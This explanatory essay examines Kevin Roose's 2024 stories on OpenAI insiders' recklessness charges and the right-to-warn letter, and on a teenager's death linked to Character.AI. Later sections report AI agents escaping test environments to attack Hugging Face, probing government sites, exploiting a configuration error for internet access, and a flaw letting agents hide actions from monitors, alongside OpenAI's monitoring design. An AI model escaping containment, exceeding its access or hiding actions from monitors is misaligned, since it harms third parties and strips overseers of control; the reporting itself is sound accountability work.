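# Kevin Roose's 2024 reporting on OpenAI insiders, safety warnings and AI companion harms

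## Kevin Roose, OpenAI and Character.AI before the two stories

In June 2024 Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, reported that a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, had accused it of racing recklessly towards human-level AI. Roose wrote that the group had also demanded the freedom to warn the public in an open letter to the AI industry. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covered the same letter for Time on 4 June.

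In October 2024 Roose reported the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who had killed himself that February after months of growing more attached to a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother held the company responsible and was about to sue it.

Although the first story is mostly about future dangers and the second is about a boy who had already died, the two companies had more in common than that difference suggests. Character.AI's founders ultimately wanted to build the same thing as OpenAI, and they were in just as much of a hurry.

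### How Roose's view of AI moved

By 2024 Roose was one of the better-known technology journalists in the United States. Besides writing his column, he hosted the Times's technology podcast, Hard Fork, with Casey Newton, founder of the tech publication Platformer. Much of his earlier work was about how the internet affects its users, a subject closer to his 2024 story about Setzer than to the one about OpenAI. On his website he lists an early investigation of deepfakes, an attempt to break his own phone addiction, and Rabbit Hole, an eight-part audio series about a young man whom YouTube's recommendations had drawn into extremism.

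Roose became famous as an AI reporter for a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was demonstrating a version of Bing with the chatbot built in. Roose loved it at first and announced that he was making Bing his default search engine. A few days later he talked to the chatbot for two hours. The Next Big Idea Club, a book club with a podcast, reported a month afterwards that Roose had trouble sleeping after the chatbot took on a persona named Sydney, declared its love for him, produced fantasies about deadly viruses and stolen nuclear codes, and said it wanted to be alive.

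The Sydney episode is better evidence about release decisions than about whether chatbots have desires. Microsoft had let outsiders use a chatbot that could begin declaring its love within a single evening. A language model's output of "I want to be alive" is not evidence that it wants anything, and the Next Big Idea Club told its audience flatly that Sydney was not sentient. Bing appears again in the OpenAI story, in an allegation about tests that skipped a safety review, and a chatbot's professions of love are at the centre of the Character.AI story.

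Three months after the Bing column, Roose (2023) published a news report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, his counterparts at the rival laboratories Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

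Roose treated these warnings with some caution. He included sceptics who thought the technology too immature to pose an existential threat and who worried more about biased and wrong answers. He observed that researchers who predicted society-wide disruption sometimes did not explain how it would happen, which is still a fair complaint about much writing on the subject. He also found it strange that executives were warning of grave risks from a product they were racing one another to build.

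That report matters for what came a year later because it records that Altman signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. When OpenAI's own staff accused the company of recklessness, the argument was over whether it behaved as if the danger was real, since its chief executive had already said it was. The report also contains an early example of the problem behind the open letter. Hinton, who had just left Google, said he did so to speak more freely about the technology's potential harms.

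In 2024, Roose spent a month making friends with chatbots. He called them "surprisingly good company" on his website and described the experience as "mostly positive" in the October column. He had also interviewed users who praised the apps. An adult journalist testing a product for a column is a very different user from a lonely ninth-grader, and Roose did not rely on his own experience when he wrote about Setzer. He wrote that claims about the apps' effects on mental health were largely unproven. He quoted Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher who had studied those effects, as saying that AI companionship is not inherently dangerous, but that there is evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users and for people going through change, as teenagers often are.

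Roose's view of AI shifted back and forth between enthusiasm and alarm. Bing thrilled him and then, within days, frightened him. He reported the extinction warning with reservations, enjoyed his AI friends, and then wrote the most damaging article about AI companions that had yet appeared in his column.

### OpenAI and AGI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control and could dismiss the chief executive. Most people first heard of the company in late 2022, when it released ChatGPT.

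Its stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do anything a human mind can do. Roose used the term in that sense in both 2024 stories, with slightly different wording. In his 2023 report on the extinction statement, he had set the bar lower, at AI that could match or exceed people "at a wide variety of tasks". The publisher of *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), his book about the race to build AGI, describes it as a computer system that can outdo humans at almost anything. An AI system could meet the 2023 definition years before it met either of the others, so any predicted date for AGI, including the one given by an OpenAI insider, depends on the definition used.

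In November 2023 the board voted to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. He was back within days, and the board soon had new members. Roose called the episode "an attempted coup", an odd phrase for a decision the board was entitled to make, and one that rather favours Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the company's most prominent researcher on the board, had voted for the dismissal. He left OpenAI in May 2024, at about the same time as another leader of its work on severe risks.

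The board's complaint was about candour, so the crisis is weak evidence that OpenAI had built something dangerous, but it does show the limits of the company's oversight. OpenAI had placed a nonprofit board above its business so that somebody other than investors could overrule the management. The board tried to do so and lost within a week. An employee who still had worries in the spring of 2024 had little reason to expect the board to act on them, and some reason to go to the newspapers.

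The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and Roose disclosed the suit in his June story. A reader may reasonably suspect that a newspaper suing a company would welcome bad news about it. The suit could have affected the story's prominence or tone, but it is harder to see how it could have affected the substance, since most of the accusers gave their names, the letter was public, other outlets reported it the same day, and the article included a reply from OpenAI's spokeswoman. Character.AI was not a party to the suit.

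### AI companions and Character.AI

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. People confide in general-purpose chatbots too, but dedicated apps do more to encourage it. In October 2024, Roose described a market in which users paid about $10 a month to create a character or choose one from a menu, then text or talk aloud with it. The software could remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user's writing style, and some apps sent AI-generated "selfies".

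Replika, Kindroid and Nomi were typical AI companion apps. Some apps allowed explicit sexual content and others had basic filters, but most were more permissive than ChatGPT or its main competitors. Many of the leading AI labs had declined to build companions because they considered it unethical or too risky.

Character.AI was the market leader, with more than 20 million users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google to start it about three years earlier. At Google, Shazeer had helped develop the transformer, the neural-network design used by nearly all modern chatbots. In 2023 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

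Character.AI differed a little from its rivals in that users created most of its characters. Anyone could make one, give it directions about how to behave, and let other people talk to it. There were versions of Elon Musk and William Shakespeare, and many fictional characters used without their owners' permission. The company's model wrote what the characters said. This turned out to matter legally, because American law treats what users post differently from what a company makes itself.

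Character.AI's terms of service allowed users aged 13 or over in the United States and 16 or over in Europe. The company told Roose that the average user spent more than an hour a day on the platform, but would not tell him how many users were under 18. He had tried the app for his column on AI friends, and it struck him as technically impressive, with very young users. Popular characters had names like "High School Simulator". One of them, a boy best friend with a secret crush on the user, had received 176 million messages.

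Shazeer said at a conference in 2023 that he left Google because large companies carried too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. He said AI companions could help billions of lonely people, and he wanted to move fast because the technology was ready now, "not in five years, when we solve all the problems". He described companions as "a cool first use case for A.G.I."

Shazeer's argument for releasing companions quickly, which he made openly on stage, has merit if they relieve loneliness and their unsolved problems can wait. In that case, every year of delay leaves lonely people without them, and a cautious company is not obviously kinder. But in 2024 there was little evidence that companions relieve loneliness. The OpenAI insiders complained of much the same attitude at their own company, which they said released products first and fixed them later.

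In 2024 he and De Freitas, who had built Character.AI, returned to Google with a number of its researchers. Google also licensed the start-up's technology. A Google spokesman told Roose that the deal gave Google access only to the underlying models, not to the chatbots or user data, and that Google had put none of the technology into its products. Character.AI kept its users and continued to run the app.

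### Roose since 2024, and his critics

Roose left the Times in 2026. He and Newton set up Machine Gods Media, which they own equally. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reported that the American public broadcaster would distribute their new show, Machine Gods. It started as a podcast that autumn, with a radio version due in early 2027. The Atlantic took Roose on as a contributing writer at the end of September, according to *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026). *The AGI Chronicles* came out on 6 October and draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

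The book places the insiders' revolt of 2024 within a longer quarrel. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) summarizes one of the book's themes as a fight among technology executives, going back a decade or more, over the possibility of rogue AI. The extract in The Atlantic covered the feud between Altman and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. People had been leaving OpenAI over its direction for years before any of them wrote an open letter.

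In *How to think about the AI gods*, an Axios digest of Roose's book and interviews, VandeHei (2026) reports that many former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things. This resembles the board's November 2023 complaint about his candour, but it is not a second, independent finding, because VandeHei was condensing Roose. Some of the people who describe Altman this way also now compete with him.

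By the time the book appeared, broadcast interviews commonly covered the OpenAI group's fears. In *Kevin Roose on AI*, for CBS News, Cunningham (2026) presented the book as an account of how the industry had arrived at a flood of reports about AI agents defying their makers. In November, David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, reviewed the year in AI with Roose on the magazine's radio programme, and their topics included rogue agents and human extinction.

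In June 2025 Roose wrote on Bluesky that "you can't be a serious critic" of AI "if you're in denial about how useful it is". Albert Burneko replied the next day with a furious essay in Defector, *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* (2025). Burneko granted that the remark was narrowly true, but argued that nobody really denies the technology has some use, and that the remark works by insinuation, making people who doubt much larger claims look unable to face facts. Those larger claims are that these systems are intelligent in any real sense, that they are a great leap forward, and that everyone had better adopt them. He also brought up Roose's record, saying that the Times columnist had talked up cryptocurrency and had then told his readers that a search engine was trying to steal him from his wife.

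So far this criticism is reasonable, and Roose's remark invited it. Burneko then considered the usual motives, which were attention, access to executives and the hope of a nice job, but settled on the stranger possibility that Roose sincerely believes all opinion is a matter of picking winners and has picked AI. Burneko called this a suspicion and gave no evidence that a reader could check.

Events since then have lent more support to one of Roose's disputed claims, that AI was the future. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* introduced 2026 as a year in which AI seemed to dominate social, economic and political debate, and in which Anthropic, a small start-up three years before, became one of the largest companies in the world. This doesn't mean that anyone has to like the technology or use it at work.

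Roose answers such critics by saying that he belongs to neither camp. When NPR (2026) announced the new show, he said most coverage of AI is "either cheerleading or doomsaying". He told Flynn and Fischer that his approach was "AI realism" and said, "We are not doomers. We are not accelerationists." (An accelerationist wants AI to advance as fast as possible.) Both statements come from the launch of a product, and neither addresses Burneko's point about insinuation.

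The two stories of 2024 are a better test, and on the whole they count against the view of Roose as a booster. He printed material that badly embarrassed both companies. He was also wary of their accusers. He told readers that some of the OpenAI group had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that critics accuse of spreading doomsday scenarios, and in the October column he wrote of "a bit of a doom-industrial complex" forming around AI and social media. A sceptic of Burneko's kind could still object to the June story, because a warning that AI may soon overpower humanity also promotes the product by suggesting how powerful it is, and because Roose printed one insider's forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe without including anyone else's estimates.

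## The charge that OpenAI was racing recklessly

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 and helped organise the group behind the open letter. He told Roose that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead without the precautions it calls for, so the charge is that OpenAI knew its models could become very dangerous and let speed override its own safeguards. The company's knowledge is easy to show, because Altman had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, but the claim that speed overrode its safeguards needs evidence.

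The charge of recklessness is separate from the accusations that OpenAI's products had already hurt people and that the company had broken the law. Existing harm was not the insiders' main complaint in June 2024. The review body at the centre of Roose's story was a private arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft, and a company that ignores its own review has broken a promise but may not have committed a crime. OpenAI could still have been reckless without hurting anyone or breaking the law, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless even if no car is coming.

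### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo's most specific allegation concerned the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body responsible for reviewing new models for major risks before release. In 2022, he said, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Colleagues told him that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board then learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and Kokotajlo said it did nothing to stop a wider release. He said this fit a general pattern in which OpenAI's safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down.

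Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The syndicated copy of the story in the NZ Herald contains only this denial, so its readers will think the claim rests on one man's word and that Microsoft disputes it.

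In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, Roose's podcast partner Casey Newton warned that readers who wanted jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. He counted only one specific complaint in Roose's article, the Bing test, and noted that Microsoft denied it. He added that the harms of language models over the past year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying".

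Microsoft then reversed itself in a second statement, which Roose added to the article after publication. Shaw acknowledged that Bing had run "a small flight," a limited trial on some users, in which some results came from an early form of GPT-4. He also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although they received approval later.

This removes the main support for Newton's objection. He reasonably reported a flat denial, but the denial was wrong, and the one specific complaint he found turned out to be true on the points Microsoft had disputed. Some of his criticism still holds. He complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their fears to particular product decisions and say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like. He suggested that their agreements with the company stopped them from saying more.

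The Bing test shows that Microsoft, one of the two partners, could skip the review and still get approval afterwards. That is a poor sign for a safeguard meant to work when the stakes are much higher. But the test was small, and Microsoft ran it, not OpenAI. Shaw confirmed which model was used and that the review was missed, but his statement did not settle whether the board failed to act after the reports of strange behaviour. Nobody has suggested that an early GPT-4 mixed into search results could have caused a catastrophe.

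Later reporting involves OpenAI's management more directly. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the India test. In the winter of 2022 he also told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central also described a Journal report that the India test went ahead without the joint safety board's approval. Both accounts come from the Journal or its reporter, so they probably count as one source. If Hagey is right, this is worse for OpenAI than anything Kokotajlo alleged, because directors can't enforce a review they believe has already happened.

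William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, complained more broadly to Roose that he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world and fixing them afterwards. The serious defence of that attitude is that users find problems no tester thought of, and that it is better to find them while the models are still weak. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes and criticises the Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi, who said in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." OpenAI calls its own version of this approach iterative deployment.

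The defence only works if somebody monitors the early release and is willing to act on what they find. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, doubted that the company was willing. Fortune (2025) reported his objection that an OpenAI blog post about its approach to safety set up a burden of proof in which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting, and otherwise you keep releasing products.

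A second example of a rushed review, this time OpenAI's own, came out in July 2024 and concerned GPT-4o, which the company had launched in May. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety testing. An OpenAI representative told the Sun Journal that he had realised in April that the timing would be tight and had agreed a "fallback plan" with the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. He also said that the preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, had the full support of top executives. The advance planning counts in OpenAI's favour, but his account suggests that the launch date limited the time for testing, when safety testing is supposed to determine the launch date.

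### Kokotajlo's plea and his forecasts

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" by spending more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks and no longer charging ahead with better models. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, he wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

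Kokotajlo is the only source for that conversation in Roose's story. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, did not address it in her statement. She said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The week before, OpenAI had announced that it was forming a safety and security committee as it began training a new flagship model. A chief executive who listens to an employee but doesn't reorganise the company around his advice may be making a mistake, but that alone is not recklessness, and a broken commitment would be better evidence of it.

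In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered it. If the sources are right, OpenAI did not provide the amount of safety research it had publicly said the problem needed.

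Kokotajlo gave more of his reasons that August in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). His worries had begun before the board crisis of November 2023, but the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. He was also disappointed that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. As he remembered it, the plan in 2022 had been for AI companies to test for long-term risks, voluntarily commit to responding when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and offer the results as a template for legislation. He called the company's opposition "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that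 OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, although a company can oppose one bill and still want a better one.

Part of Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI had been to forecast AI progress, and Roose reported his forecasts. In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, Kokotajlo had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he thought there was a 50 percent chance it would arrive by 2027. He put his p(doom), the probability that advanced AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity, at 70 percent.

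Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 gives equal weight to both outcomes, so neither can prove him right or wrong. A single outcome can only favour one forecaster over another. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 5 percent. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the result favours the sceptic by a little under two to one, because the sceptic thought that outcome 95 percent likely and Kokotajlo thought it 50 percent likely. If AGI does arrive, the result favours Kokotajlo by ten to one. Testing whether his 50 percent forecasts are reliable in general would require a long list of them, about half of which should come true.

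The 70 percent estimate is even harder to check, because it came with no date and concerns something that can't be repeated. I read it as a report of how worried a well-placed person was.

Kokotajlo's forecasts matter less to the charge than their prominence in the story suggests, because someone who thinks AGI is distant can still accept that Microsoft skipped a review. The forecasts do affect how serious that lapse was. If there is a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, as he forecast, almost any haste is reckless, but if the danger is remote, one missed approval is closer to sloppy paperwork. In 2024, the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun held that AGI was still decades away and that talk of a threat to humanity was overhyped, as Goldman reported.

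### The departures

A number of safety researchers began leaving OpenAI in the spring of 2024. In April the company fired two researchers, Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the superalignment team. Platformer noted that Aschenbrenner was reportedly fired for leaking. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team together, resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Neither he nor Sutskever signed the open letter, but Roose reported that their departures spurred other former employees to speak out.

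By August, about 14 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had left, by Kokotajlo's count, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," Kokotajlo told Goldman. He thought people were individually giving up. An OpenAI spokesperson responded with nearly the same sentence about its proud track record that Held had given Roose in June. OpenAI could have given a better answer, some of which Kokotajlo supplied himself. Part of the superalignment staff had moved to other teams and continued with similar projects, other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models, and the company had just appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

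Brundage resigned in October 2024, and the AGI Readiness team he led closed when he left. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported. The safety teams now answered to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less leverage to delay a product.

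The most disputed case is the Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web printed this denial above its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams now look after the separate risks, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team.

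This may even be an improvement. The Next Web argued that a central risk team can end up filing warnings without acting on them, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch more. The drawback is that no single group sees all the risks, and outsiders have a harder time knowing whom to blame.

Resignations are good evidence that people lost confidence. These people knew the company from the inside, and some gave up a lot to leave. Kokotajlo was prepared to forfeit equity worth about $1.7 million. But they could be sincere and still be wrong, and Kokotajlo admitted to Goldman that he could not speak for everyone who left. People also change jobs for money or for a more interesting problem. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, went on to join Murati's start-up. Other teams lost people too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* described a wave of exits in the summer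 of 2026 that included the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer, the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. One source in the article called the departures an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. Losing 14 out of 30 people looks alarming, but the figure is hard to interpret without a normal rate of turnover to compare it with.

When half of a group leaves, whatever their motives, fewer experienced people remain to do the checking, and those who stay are likely to be the ones who worry least. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink for this reason, and said it was no surprise when companies concluded that winning the race themselves would be good for humanity.

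### The warnings before the 2026 breach

In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models under test had broken out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages and reported them in September, in an article republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees said that no additional security protocols followed.

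This fits the definition of recklessness better than anything in Roose's 2024 story. Staff warned of a risk, and the people in charge heard them and went ahead anyway, citing the schedule. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, compared it to the Ford Pinto scandal and wanted the management replaced. I think that goes a little further than the evidence, because the published accounts do not establish that the models escaped through the gap the employees described, or that closing it would have stopped them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), summarised the Times report and noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes. It also relayed employees' statements that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

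OpenAI's own publications support part of what the employees said. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) concluded from the company's technical report on the breach that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

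OpenAI did then slow down, which is evidence that its safeguards can delay its work. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework required. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

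The new monitoring system uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, roughly a word or part of one. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and the reasoning available to them. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If the activity looks like a serious breach, the system pages staff, who are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a large amount, and it gives some idea of how much computing power the company had been saving when it monitored less.

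In September, OpenAI announced a second pause in training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, after about a week.

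At the end of that month, twenty House Democrats were still asking Altman to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, sent on 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, on the day of the new letter, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. A replay is an easier test than live detection because the engineers already know what happened. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not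 verified the fixes when they published in October.

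## The right to warn

Employees are often the first people to learn that a safeguard has failed. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit paperwork included a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Departing employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and told Roose that the $1.7 million he stood to lose was the vast majority of his net worth.

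OpenAI employees who spoke freely risked losing years of pay they had already earned. Some companies instead offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, which those who would rather talk can turn down without being worse off.

Vox reported on the papers that May, and OpenAI backed down. It said it had never taken vested equity back from a former employee and never would. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from their agreements. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about them. OpenAI had no need to carry out the threat if it made people sign, so its record of never doing so is less reassuring than it sounds.

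In *My Perspective on "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders accused Altman of minimising the problem and claiming ignorance. He added that OpenAI had still not said whether it would stop critics from ever selling their equity. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell their equity on the stock market, and a permanent ban on selling would leave it worth little more than if it had been cancelled.

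The agreements may also have been illegal. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), whistleblowers said in July that they had filed a complaint about the agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarises the allegations that staff needed OpenAI's approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and had to give up government whistleblower payments. OpenAI said it had since corrected the agreements.

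### Criticism, confidential information and trade secrets

Dropping the nondisparagement clause solved only part of the problem. Former employees who are free to call OpenAI reckless may still be unable to explain why if they signed a confidentiality agreement, which is a promise not to disclose the company's non-public information.

Saunders defines confidential information as any non-public information about a company, including its internal discussions and how its safety systems work. Trade secrets, which he groups with intellectual property, are a small part of this. They are facts about how the company's AI and software work that another organisation could use to copy the technology, weakening the company's competitive advantage.

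He gives the example of a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. A nondisparagement agreement can forbid a former employee from saying publicly that the company has a poor attitude to fairness, even if that is true. Repeating what colleagues said would break a confidentiality agreement. Neither statement reveals a trade secret, because no competitor could build anything with it. Companies have other good reasons for confidentiality, such as their customers' privacy, but the fear of being copied can't justify keeping a conversation like this secret.

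### The open letter

The open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that AI companies know things the public doesn't about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how serious the various risks are. The signatories argued that these companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Ordinary whistleblower laws, which forbid retaliation against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The signatories concluded that until governments can oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and so must be free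 to speak.

Most of this is hard to dispute, but the remedy doesn't suit the problem well. The signatories said that companies could not all be relied on to share information voluntarily, and then asked the same companies for voluntary promises. One answer is that outsiders can often see when a company sues or dismisses a critic, even though they can't see what information it withholds. Saunders described the principles as pointing towards future laws and company policies, and Kokotajlo's group also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry.

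The letter asks companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with anyone's vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
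3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise these concerns with the public too, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that an AI system is causing harm or could cause it. Almost any system could cause some harm, and the definition sets no standard for how good the argument must be. This looseness matters little when an employee only wants to express an opinion, but much more when confidential documents are involved.

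Thirteen people signed the letter, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Roose wrote that the group included nine OpenAI insiders, but the letter's own list is the better source for the count. Nanda was the only current employee of a leading AI company to sign by name. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former employees. Kokotajlo said the current employees did so because they feared retaliation. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher, endorsed the letter.

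### Going public as a last resort

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The third already lets employees discuss confidential matters in public if they protect trade secrets, but the fourth has no such exception. Saunders wrote that it applies to all confidential information related to a concern, which by his definition includes trade secrets. Taken literally, the principle would commit a company to not punishing someone who published its most valuable secrets, as long as they bore on a risk and other processes had failed.

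The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. But they did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed.

Saunders imagines an employee, Eve, whose company promises to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. She reports a concern, hears nothing for 30 days and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. The failure here is easy to establish because the company missed its deadline. It would be harder to establish if the company replied on day 29 that it had studied her concern and disagreed. Eve, still thinking she was right, might well conclude that the process had failed, while the company would say that it had worked. Saunders thought companies should avoid retaliating against employees who go public claiming that the process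 failed, which comes close to letting Eve decide her own dispute with the company.

Leaving the decision to the company would be worse. The independent organisation in the second principle would be a better judge. Saunders hoped it would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. A court could also decide whether Eve's belief was reasonable, but only after she had spoken, so she could not be sure beforehand that the law would protect her.

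Security is a harder problem, because nobody can take back a public disclosure. An employee who tells a reporter about an unrepaired flaw in a company's monitoring also tells anyone who wants to exploit it. Giving the same details to a regulator would be much less dangerous, so there is a strong case for telling only the regulator, provided that one exists and has the expertise to understand the report. The United States had no dedicated regulator of advanced AI in 2024.

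Under the principle, employees keep the freedom to go straight to the public only while their company has no adequate process for raising concerns. This counts in the principle's favour because it gives a company that fears leaks a good reason to build one.

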